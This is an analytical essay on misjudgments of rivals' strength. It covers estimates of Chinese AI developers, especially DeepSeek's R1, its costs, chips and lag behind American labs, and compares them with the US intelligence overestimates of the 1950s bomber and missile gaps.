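*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post published after DeepSeek's R1, collects predictions by prominent commentators and argues that they show "a systematic underestimation" of China's technical ability and of how much priority it gave to AI. The examples include a podcast remark by Connor Leahy, the head of a small AI safety company, that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, as well as predictions by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and by forum members. None of these people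 worked at a frontier developer.

The author looked for predictions that failed because they underestimated China and found some. That does not show that overestimates are rare, since anyone could assemble an equally one-sided list of them.

Commenters also disputed several entries. Leahy replied that only American companies were driving the race when he spoke two years earlier, and that he had since changed his views. Others pointed out that some quotations were about what the Chinese government wanted, such as AI it could control, not what Chinese companies could build. One writer quoted on the list said he had only noted a lack of evidence that China was racing to build human-level AI. He added that DeepSeek's models had not advanced the frontier of ability, though they might have improved the performance available at a given cost.

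The post's author, who had set out to document underestimates of China, insisted in the comments that Chinese developers had "obviously caught up". Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of seven months suggests that this was an overestimate.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single state-backed AI programme, also refers to evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress. In July 2026 Axios ran a headline that China had erased America's AI lead, although Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch's index. Neither the post nor the proposal includes a systematic count of such errors, so the evidence shows at most that outsiders have misjudged China in both directions.

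### Why the estimates are hard to score

Most of these judgements compare a rival with the estimator's own company, so an error about either one will distort the result. If a positive error means judging a company too strong,

error in the rival's lead = error about the rival − error about oneself

Musk was roughly right about Google but rated OpenAI much too low, so he overestimated Google's lead. The table records this as an overestimate of Google, although his mistake was mainly about OpenAI.

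Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to judge. In the 2016 email, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind", presumably an AI as capable as a person, would pass 10% within two or three years but might not reach 50%. DeepMind did not create one in that time. A common way to grade such a forecast, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and here a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. But an event correctly given a 50% chance fails to happen half the time, so it would take dozens of Musk's forecasts, rather than one, to show whether he was too worried about DeepMind.

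Musk's "0%. Not 1%." is a more extreme case. Another standard scoring method penalizes a forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If OpenAI became relevant, a forecast of 1% would receive a penalty of 4.6, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. Musk escapes the penalty only because his forecast was conditional on OpenAI not changing dramatically, and OpenAI did change.

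A rival's actual capabilities may also stay hidden for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI companies, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. Someone who immediately checks an estimate against released models may count a correct guess about an internal model as an overestimate. Benchmark scores can also change later. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points on its coding index in October and 55 in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 62 to 58.

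### Pace, challengers and lasting leads

Errors about the pace of AI in general can look like errors about a rival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes a contest in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and AI experts underestimated it even more. On FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release. If a developer knows its rival's present ability exactly but expects time horizons to double every seven months when they actually double every four, the rival's horizon will grow eightfold in a year instead of the expected 3.3-fold. The developer will have underestimated the rival by a factor of 2.4 without any mistaken belief about that rival in particular.

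People inside the companies have also overestimated progress. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. A developer that believed this would have expected too much of both itself and its rivals by 2020.

Several errors in the table were about which companies would become serious rivals and had little to do with gaps in months or scores. Scott dismissed the leaders, Google did not anticipate ChatGPT, and the Google employee expected hobbyists to win. Google and Scott both had plenty of public information about their rivals but did not treat it as important.

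Musk was right that Google was ahead in 2018 but wrong to conclude that its lead would last and that no other developer could matter. Since then leads have become much shorter. On the Artificial Analysis index, Google ranked first among developers in February 2026, sixth or seventh in August, first again in late October and third in mid-November. An accurate estimate of Google's position could be badly out of date by the time another developer had finished a round of safety tests.

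## What did American developers get wrong about DeepSeek?

At a conference in Washington in June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, described briefings the company gave senior US officials before it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the model about five months later.

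OpenAI got the timing right, but Mulligan told the conference it had not expected that the first company to catch up "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab". The evidence for the forecast is Mulligan's account, which she gave about nine months after the briefings, in a job that depends on officials' trust.

### From o1 to R1

Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes at great length. It can try an approach, check the result and start again before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024.

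DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had spun off in 2023, released an ordinary open-weight model called V3 in December 2024. It made its reasoning model, R1, by giving V3's base version further training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), of DeepSeek, describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They used problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic with answers that a program could check. The model tried each problem 16 times and, leaving aside an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

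score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts were right, each right one would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody showed this early version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but its success rate on a mathematics contest for high-school students rose from 16% to 78%. Further training, partly on examples that people had edited, made the model's reasoning easier to read.

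DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1 first appeared. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek had published scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics, but o1 did much better on a test of factual knowledge (47% against 30%).

On 27 January, investors sold technology shares. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. V3 and its training cost had been public for a month by then.

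### How cheaply

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It had used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. The figure assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated beside its cost figure that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, and it used a rental rate in place of what DeepSeek spent on buying and running its chips.

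V3's reported training cost looked tiny because people compared it with much larger sums. Sam Altman had said in 2023 that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News, and American companies were spending billions in total. A closer comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered notably better than V3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that it had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that figure also covers a single model's training, V3 was perhaps five to nine times cheaper, which is a real saving but far from a thousandfold one.

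Other people made the opposite mistake and suspected DeepSeek of hiding costs. Epoch AI checked the figure against V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and found that 2,048 chips could have trained it in 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed. It concluded the figure was plausible and, if anything, high for a model of that design.

DeepSeek did not initially say what it cost to turn V3 into R1. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, argued that DeepSeek left this out deliberately, because the true amount of compute would reveal that it had more chips than people thought. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million. In September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek disclosed that the cost was $294,000, for a run on 512 H800s, a quarter as many chips as V3 had needed. Unless DeepSeek was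 lying, SemiAnalysis was wrong about the motive.

Epoch AI's estimate had come within a factor of four partly by luck, because two errors mostly cancelled out. DeepSeek hadn't published a batch size, so Epoch used one from DeepSeek's earlier work, which implied about 520 million practice answers. Guo and colleagues' later figures imply about 5 million for the main stage. Epoch had also assumed that DeepSeek used its chips far more efficiently than it did.

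### How many chips

DeepSeek's total resources were harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published cost of V3. Both figures could be correct, since V3's final run would have used only 4% of those chips.

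Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In the essay he corrected this to a mixture of the three types, worth about $1 billion, and said he could not be certain the reports were true. He still concluded from them that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American developers.

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's compute at the equivalent of only 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to *DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, so the H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would already have equaled 20,000 H100s in January 2025. If Liang is right, SemiAnalysis and Amodei overestimated DeepSeek's compute by at least a factor of two.

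Liang has reasons to give a low number. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China, and NDTV reported that American authorities opened an investigation into DeepSeek's chips shortly after R1 came out. He may also have left out High-Flyer's chips, which SemiAnalysis counted.

Some of the suspicion about the chips behind R1 has eased. Nvidia confirmed that it delivered the H800s before American restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s, an older chip, for early experiments, and High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of those in 2021, before any restrictions. None of this rules out the possibility that DeepSeek also had H100s.

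In November 2026, Will DePue examined the parameters of Chinese open-weight models for Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek's latest models contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are under American export restrictions, while its earlier models match the Hopper generation. DePue cautions that the patterns identify the hardware that created the parameters but do not prove that the same hardware trained the models. The patterns also do not show how many chips DeepSeek has.

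### Which company

Mulligan's claim that a Chinese company was the first to catch up is disputable. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues noted that it was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the benchmarks Google reported, though there were only three. If Google's model counts, another American company caught up with OpenAI in about three months, and OpenAI had slightly overestimated its lead in its forecast.

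DeepSeek's progress was also easier to spot than the word "surprise" suggests. SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months, and Amodei wrote that V3 was the release that "should have made people take notice", adding that Anthropic had. In the V3 report, DeepSeek explained that it had used models from a "DeepSeek-R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning, so anyone who read the report in December could have learned that DeepSeek had a reasoning model weeks before R1 came out.

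Mulligan's remark does not show whether or how OpenAI had rated DeepSeek in particular. The company may have had a sound estimate of how long its method would stay exclusive without asking who would copy it first.

### By what means

Within days, people were arguing about whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, alleged that it had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details of the evidence (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

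Guo and colleagues answered in DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek had not added such answers on purpose. During the review, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that it was true, but said other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that the method worked well enough without copying.

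DeepSeek's reasoning ability probably came from its own training. OpenAI's o1 showed users only the final answer, so an ordinary customer could not have collected the reasoning steps that a rival would most want to copy. Some of OpenAI's text almost certainly reached V3 through the web, and perhaps by other routes. OpenAI repeated its accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models in a February 2026 memo to Congress, but the dispute now concerns newer models.

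A rival developer that believed R1 was mostly a copy would have expected DeepSeek to struggle without access to American models. It would also have paid less attention to a training method that Sun thinks influenced almost all later research of this kind in 2025.

### How durable

In the months after R1, people gave very different figures for the distance between Chinese and American developers.

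| Who | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before September 2024 | Its competitors with itself | 4 to 6 months |
| Amodei | January 2025 | V3 with American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2025 | V3 with American developers' models | About 6 months |
| Lee Kai-fu | 2025 | China with the United States, in some areas | 3 months |
| Unnamed American AI executive | April 2025 | China with the United States | Nearer 3 months than 18 |

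Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, thought the gap had previously been six to nine months, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*. The unnamed executive's remark opens a report on DeepSeek by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China. Epoch AI later calculated an average lag of seven months, so the executive was right to reject 18 months, but three was too short as a general measure. Amodei's range and Epoch's early estimate have proved more accurate.

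DeepSeek did not keep up the pace of R1. NDTV reported in February 2026 that it had released only minor upgrades since, although it had hoped to launch a model for agents in late 2025. V4 arrived that spring, and DeepSeek itself rated V4 Pro below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, which is within the range that Amodei had given for V3. By these estimates, apart from R1, DeepSeek's general position hardly changed in more than a year.

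In January 2025, Amodei and SemiAnalysis both explained why DeepSeek's closeness to the leading developers might be temporary. Reasoning models were new, and a developer with a good ordinary model could get large gains from a small amount of extra training. Amodei thought that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for a huge improvement, so several companies could briefly produce comparable models. He expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, and SemiAnalysis also expected the gap to widen. Both were right about DeepSeek but less clearly right about China, since Z.ai and Moonshot later came within about four to six months of the leaders on some broad measures.

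Amodei also predicted that the gap in chips would grow. In January 2025 he guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many as the major American developers. By June 2026 a single American site, Colossus 2, had a million H100-equivalents. A month later Liang claimed that his whole company had a fiftieth as many.

DeepSeek's prices stayed low even after its models fell behind the leading American ones. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to OpenAI's profit margin. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a research firm found DeepSeek's V4-Flash more than 100 times cheaper to run on its tests than Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model. When CAISI compared V4 with a small American model of more similar ability, V4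 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

### Was the alarm the mistake?

Amodei argued that V3 was "on trend" and that the public had misread it. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold every year. By his account, American companies had developed the models he compared V3 with about a year earlier, and he judged V3 to be weaker by a further factor of two:

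4 × 2 = 8

A model on the trend line would therefore cost an eighth as much to train as its American predecessor. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, the trend predicts $3.75 million for V3, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million was more than expected.

The argument depends on Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain. In 2020, his own team estimated a factor of only 1.68, excluding gains from better hardware. At that rate, the same calculation predicts a cost of about $9 million, which makes V3 look well ahead of the trend. Progress has probably sped up since 2020, as Amodei believes, and Patel and colleagues also cite a factor of four. The higher figure is more plausible, but calling V3 "on trend" is less precise than it sounds.

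Amodei's view of Nvidia was better supported. He expected companies to spend the savings from cheaper training on better models rather than buy fewer chips, so he thought investors were wrong to sell. By its own figures, OpenAI roughly tripled its computing capacity in 2025, and SemiAnalysis was already seeing higher prices for Nvidia's chips in the week of the stock crash.

Amodei had an interest in calming people down about a competitor and in showing that American policy had not failed. Still, he did not dismiss R1, and he thought it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. A trend line can predict a price and a date, but not which company will get there first. Mulligan and Amodei agree that this was significant, even though she described a shock and he described an expected result.

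### What people used it to argue for

Amodei's essay was mainly a case for stricter limits on chip exports to China. He argued that DeepSeek's success did not show the limits had failed, because he believed it had tens of thousands of chips, and the limits were meant to keep China from getting the millions he thought the most powerful future models would need. A billion dollars' worth of chips, he reasoned, is much easier to hide than a hundred billion dollars' worth. This argument holds even if Liang's lower figure is right, although a smaller stock would make DeepSeek's engineering more impressive and weaken Amodei's claim that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

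Mike Kuiken, a member of a US government commission on China, drew a different lesson, telling The Washington Times that limits on chips push Chinese engineers to find new solutions that better-supplied American companies have less need to look for. V3 uses many techniques that reduce memory use and communication between chips, which fits his account, though Amodei denied that the limits were the main cause. DeepSeek's design choices can't settle the question, because a company with plenty of chips would also want to use them efficiently.

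The House committee called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and alleged that it had built its model with stolen American technology. The Cipher Brief, a website on intelligence and security, used the surprise to argue that American intelligence agencies should devote more effort to foreign technology, including technology with no direct military use. Stoyanovich, testifying to Congress in 2025, saw an opportunity, arguing that DeepSeek had shown that advanced models need only "relatively modest resources" and had helped to make American AI research more open and collaborative. Her claim about resources relies on the published training cost, which leaves out the experiments that a university would also have to pay for.

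OpenAI assessed the contest again in January 2026, in a post for the first anniversary of R1 that NetEase reproduced in full. It wrote that the United States still led in ability and that a shortage of compute had made China's progress in 2025 uneven. But it also called the contest "complex and challenging to forecast" and said another "seismic shock" was possible, perhaps in hardware. This time it did not estimate the lead in months.

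## What was the missile gap, and how was it misjudged?

Most of what outsiders know about how AI developers judge one another comes from leaks, lawsuits and speeches. The missile gap is far better documented, because the American government has declassified its estimates of Soviet forces, the dissents that agencies attached to them and the CIA's own inquiries into the mistake.

In December 1957, American intelligence agencies warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In mid-1961 it had four launchers. The agencies wrote joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, for the president and other senior officials. In the 1950s, a board under the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, drafted each estimate from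 contributions by the CIA, the State Department and the armed services. An agency that disagreed could add its own figures in a footnote.

### The bomber gap

A similar mistake about aircraft came first. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched the Soviet Aviation Day display and counted 28 Bisons, new heavy bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. The planes passed in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the same ten aircraft, probably the whole fleet, had apparently flown past more than once. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

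Air Force analysts also worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory that made the Bison, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and would speed up with practice, and that the Soviet Union would build a second factory. In 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that the other bases had no Bisons.

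Economists at the CIA found the error by reading the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building the planes in batches of five, not ten, and producing about half as many as the Air Force assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The Soviet Union eventually built 93 Bisons.

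Kaplan argues that the missile forecast grew directly out of this failure. American studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its targets in the United States. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence "essentially changed" the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, gives a gentler account in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, recalling that evidence of Soviet progress on missiles was growing while the bombers failed to appear. The two accounts are compatible, because there was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM but almost none about how many it would build.

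### Sputnik and the forecasts

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket, which the Americans called the SS-6, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower was less surprised than the public. His aide Andrew Goodpaster recalls in Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that Eisenhower had worried about such a launch for three years or more, mainly because of what it would reveal about Soviet missiles.

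In November a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower the Gaither Report. He had asked about shelters against nuclear attack, but the panel, relying on Air Force intelligence, urged him to speed up work on missiles and raise military spending by half. He kept the report secret and largely ignored it, but its conclusions leaked.

The agencies were making their most extreme forecasts at about the same time. In November they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. In December they moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In August 1958 they moved it back to 1961 or 1962 and forecast 100 missiles in 1960.

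In February 1960 the agencies began counting launchers rather than missiles, because a missile without a launch site is no threat. They also began to disagree openly. The table gives their figures for mid-1961, taken from the estimates, Bird and Bird's collection, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
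|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 (the CIA's preferred figure) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | No dissent |
| Later CIA count | 4 | | |

The February 1960 estimate was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, for a date only 16 months away. The agencies disagreed even more about later years. In August 1960, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's director expected the Soviet Union to have about 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, but the actual number was 91.

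Each military service's estimate of the Soviet missile force suited its own budget. The Air Force was to operate most of America's long-range missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying more. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money and had reason to prefer a low estimate. Like the Air Force, missile makers had an interest in high estimates. In August 1958, Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told CIA director Allen Dulles that Dulles's own staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. Lanphier came to the meeting with Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president.

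The armed services disagreed, and both sides' arguments fitted the evidence that analysts had at the time. The Army and Navy argued that the SS-6 missile weighed up to 500,000 pounds and needed railways and huge fuel stores, so American intelligence would have noticed if many launch sites were being built. They also said that the Soviet Union usually built a trial site at its test range before deploying a missile, and that none had appeared there until 1960. The Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and were hiding the launch sites.

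### What the analysts could see

American radar and listening stations tracked Soviet missile tests. In 1959, a panel of experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft used the data to correctly estimate that the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead.

The panel also saw fewer tests than it had expected. The Soviet Union had carried out ten by November 1958, and the panel had predicted another 20 to 30 by July 1959. By late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was deliberate rather than a crash effort, but it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

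Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note about them in February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the agencies had reasonably good evidence for their description of the missile, but that their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". They would have preferred to leave out figures, and gave them only because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to.

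The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the estimate of that June, shows how they arrived at figures anyway. Analysts had examined about 100 places where launch sites might exist and ruled out most of them. Apart from the test range, they could not positively identify a single one. They judged that two to four sites were probably in operation, and that a typical site had four or six launchers. That makes

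2 × 4 = 8 to 4 × 6 = 24 launchers

This is almost exactly the range of 10 to 25 that the agencies adopted three months later. But the June estimate was 50 to 100, because the analysts also allowed for sites they might have missed. This allowance was several times larger than the number they had evidence for. Their sources did not cover large parts of the Soviet Union, so they thought it unsafe to conclude from a lack of evidence that there were no missiles.

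The analysts also relied on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. They calculated that about 50 launchers would be enough to hit the 25 largest American metropolitan areas, and that about 100 might badly damage the air bases of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers. Soviet leaders had good reasons to want several hundred launchers, so the analysts expected them to build that many. The analysts admitted using American standards for how much damage would be enough.

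Some analysts tried to draw conclusions from the lack of evidence. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen any sign of work on that scale. Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor found this baffling, but it did not persuade the agencies to cut their forecasts sharply.

Intelligence officers also thought it was worse to underestimate Soviet forces than to overestimate them. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that they hedged towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring defeat. In June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, went further. He wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers, because officials needed to plan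 for it. Such a figure can be useful if readers know it is an upper limit, but in public debate people often treated what the Soviet Union could build as what it was building.

### Khrushchev's boasts

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also said that long-range missiles were coming off the assembly line "like sausages". In a paper that June, Proctor and Inlow accepted the mass-production claim as fact.

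Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles were convincing because they were partly true. The SS-6 was a powerful and generally reliable rocket, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union fired a version with a lighter nose cone about 7,000 nautical miles into the Pacific, far enough to reach any target in the United States from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. But Khrushchev lied about how many missiles he had, and the Americans could not check.

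The SS-6 was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and the missile took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and to concentrate on a smaller successor, the SS-7. The Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, partly because it also used the missile to launch spacecraft, and analysts took the tests as a sign that wide deployment was near.

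The June 1961 estimate contained a strong hint of the truth. According to a footnote, Soviet officers who worked with missiles had said that their country exaggerated each success to support the pretence that it had hundreds of ICBMs. The source had been reliable before, but the agencies did not treat the report as conclusive.

### Spy planes, satellites and a spy

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union began in 1956. Only 24 were flown, and they produced good photographs of the missile test ranges but missed most of the areas where launch sites might be. Eisenhower, who worried about Soviet protests and hoped for an arms agreement, stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy.

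On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. His targets included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected launch sites. CIA historians believe the mission would have identified launch facilities at both, which might have shown a year earlier that the Soviet Union was moving to a newer missile.

The next source was Corona, a secret programme of satellites that dropped their film back to Earth. The first successful mission, in August 1960, took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. A flight in December covered Plesetsk, but the pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and analysts needed many more of them to show that there were no launch sites elsewhere.

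Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had offered his services to the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. The reaction was slow, which Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, attributes to doubts about his reliability and to how badly his account clashed with what analysts expected.

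In June and July, better satellite photographs showed two launch complexes still under construction and showed that many suspected sites were not missile sites. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. On 21 September they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a document the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Only the Air Force dissented, holding that there had been about 50 in the middle of the year.

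The new evidence also improved the forecasts. The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

### Where the figure of four comes from

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs when the United States had about forty. The researcher Haydn Belfield dates these figures to June 1961.

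The Soviet Union did have four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, but neither of that year's US estimates contains that figure. In June the main figure was 50 to 100, and even the Army and Navy wrote only "a few". In September the lowest figure was ten, although the agencies allowed that the Soviet Union might be able to fire only "a token ICBM salvo". The figure of four comes from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird's collection. The history draws on later analysis of the whole Soviet programme and shows four launchers in mid-1960, four in mid-1961 and 38 in mid-1962.

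June 1961 is therefore a correct date for the size of the Soviet force, but Americans did not yet know that size. Even the September estimate was 2.5 to six times too high.

Ellsberg's figure of forty American ICBMs is harder to confirm, because the United States was adding missiles quickly. Another count gives 57 American ICBMs that autumn, against ten Soviet ones. By any of these figures, the United States was ahead. ICBMs were only part of each side's forces, though. According to the September estimate, most of the Soviet capacity to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarines.

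### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, spoke of a "missile gap" on 14 August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Robert McNamara, later his defence secretary, said that Senator Stuart Symington had leaked the Air Force's figures to Kennedy.

In July 1960, during the campaign, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Air Command and Dulles gave Kennedy secret briefings. He kept talking about the gap afterwards, and some historians conclude that he knew the claim was false and used it anyway.

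The estimates make it doubtful that Kennedy learned from these briefings that there was no gap, because the agencies did not believe that themselves. On 1 August 1960, days after the briefings, Dulles's preferred forecast was about 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. In late 1957 the United States had planned to have only 65 ICBMs in 1961. If Dulles gave Kennedy his own view, he described a gap of more than two to one, and Strategic Air Command would probably have described a larger one. Kennedy could have learned that the evidence was thin and that the agencies disagreed, but he did not tell voters so.

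Eisenhower was sceptical of the missile gap. The U-2 photographs he saw did not settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed, though writers often say they disproved the gap. His own agencies' secret estimates remained high until after he left office.

During the presidential transition, Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who had advised Eisenhower, told Kennedy that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy swore, reportedly more in anger than in relief. In February 1961 McNamara, who had looked at the Corona photographs himself, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

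As early as March, McNamara wanted the intelligence agencies to re-examine all the evidence and narrow the range of their estimate as far as they reasonably could, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961), a memo about the coming estimate. Yet in June the agencies still told Kennedy that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. Kennedy faced a confrontation with Khrushchev over Berlin that summer, and he learned that the June figure was in doubt only at the start of September. Throughout the crisis, he had contradictory advice about how many Soviet missiles could hit the United States. In 1963 Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened.

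### What the gap caused

The public heard the news in stages. On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in the Washington Post that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. Alsop had been one of the most outspoken people warning of a gap. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the correction official in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said that even after a surprise Soviet attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

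The administration wanted Khrushchev to know that his bluff had failed. Only weeks earlier, Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, had told Kennedy for the CIA that the Soviet Union was taking steps to display its military strength and its readiness to use it, a display that Gilpatric's speech then undercut.

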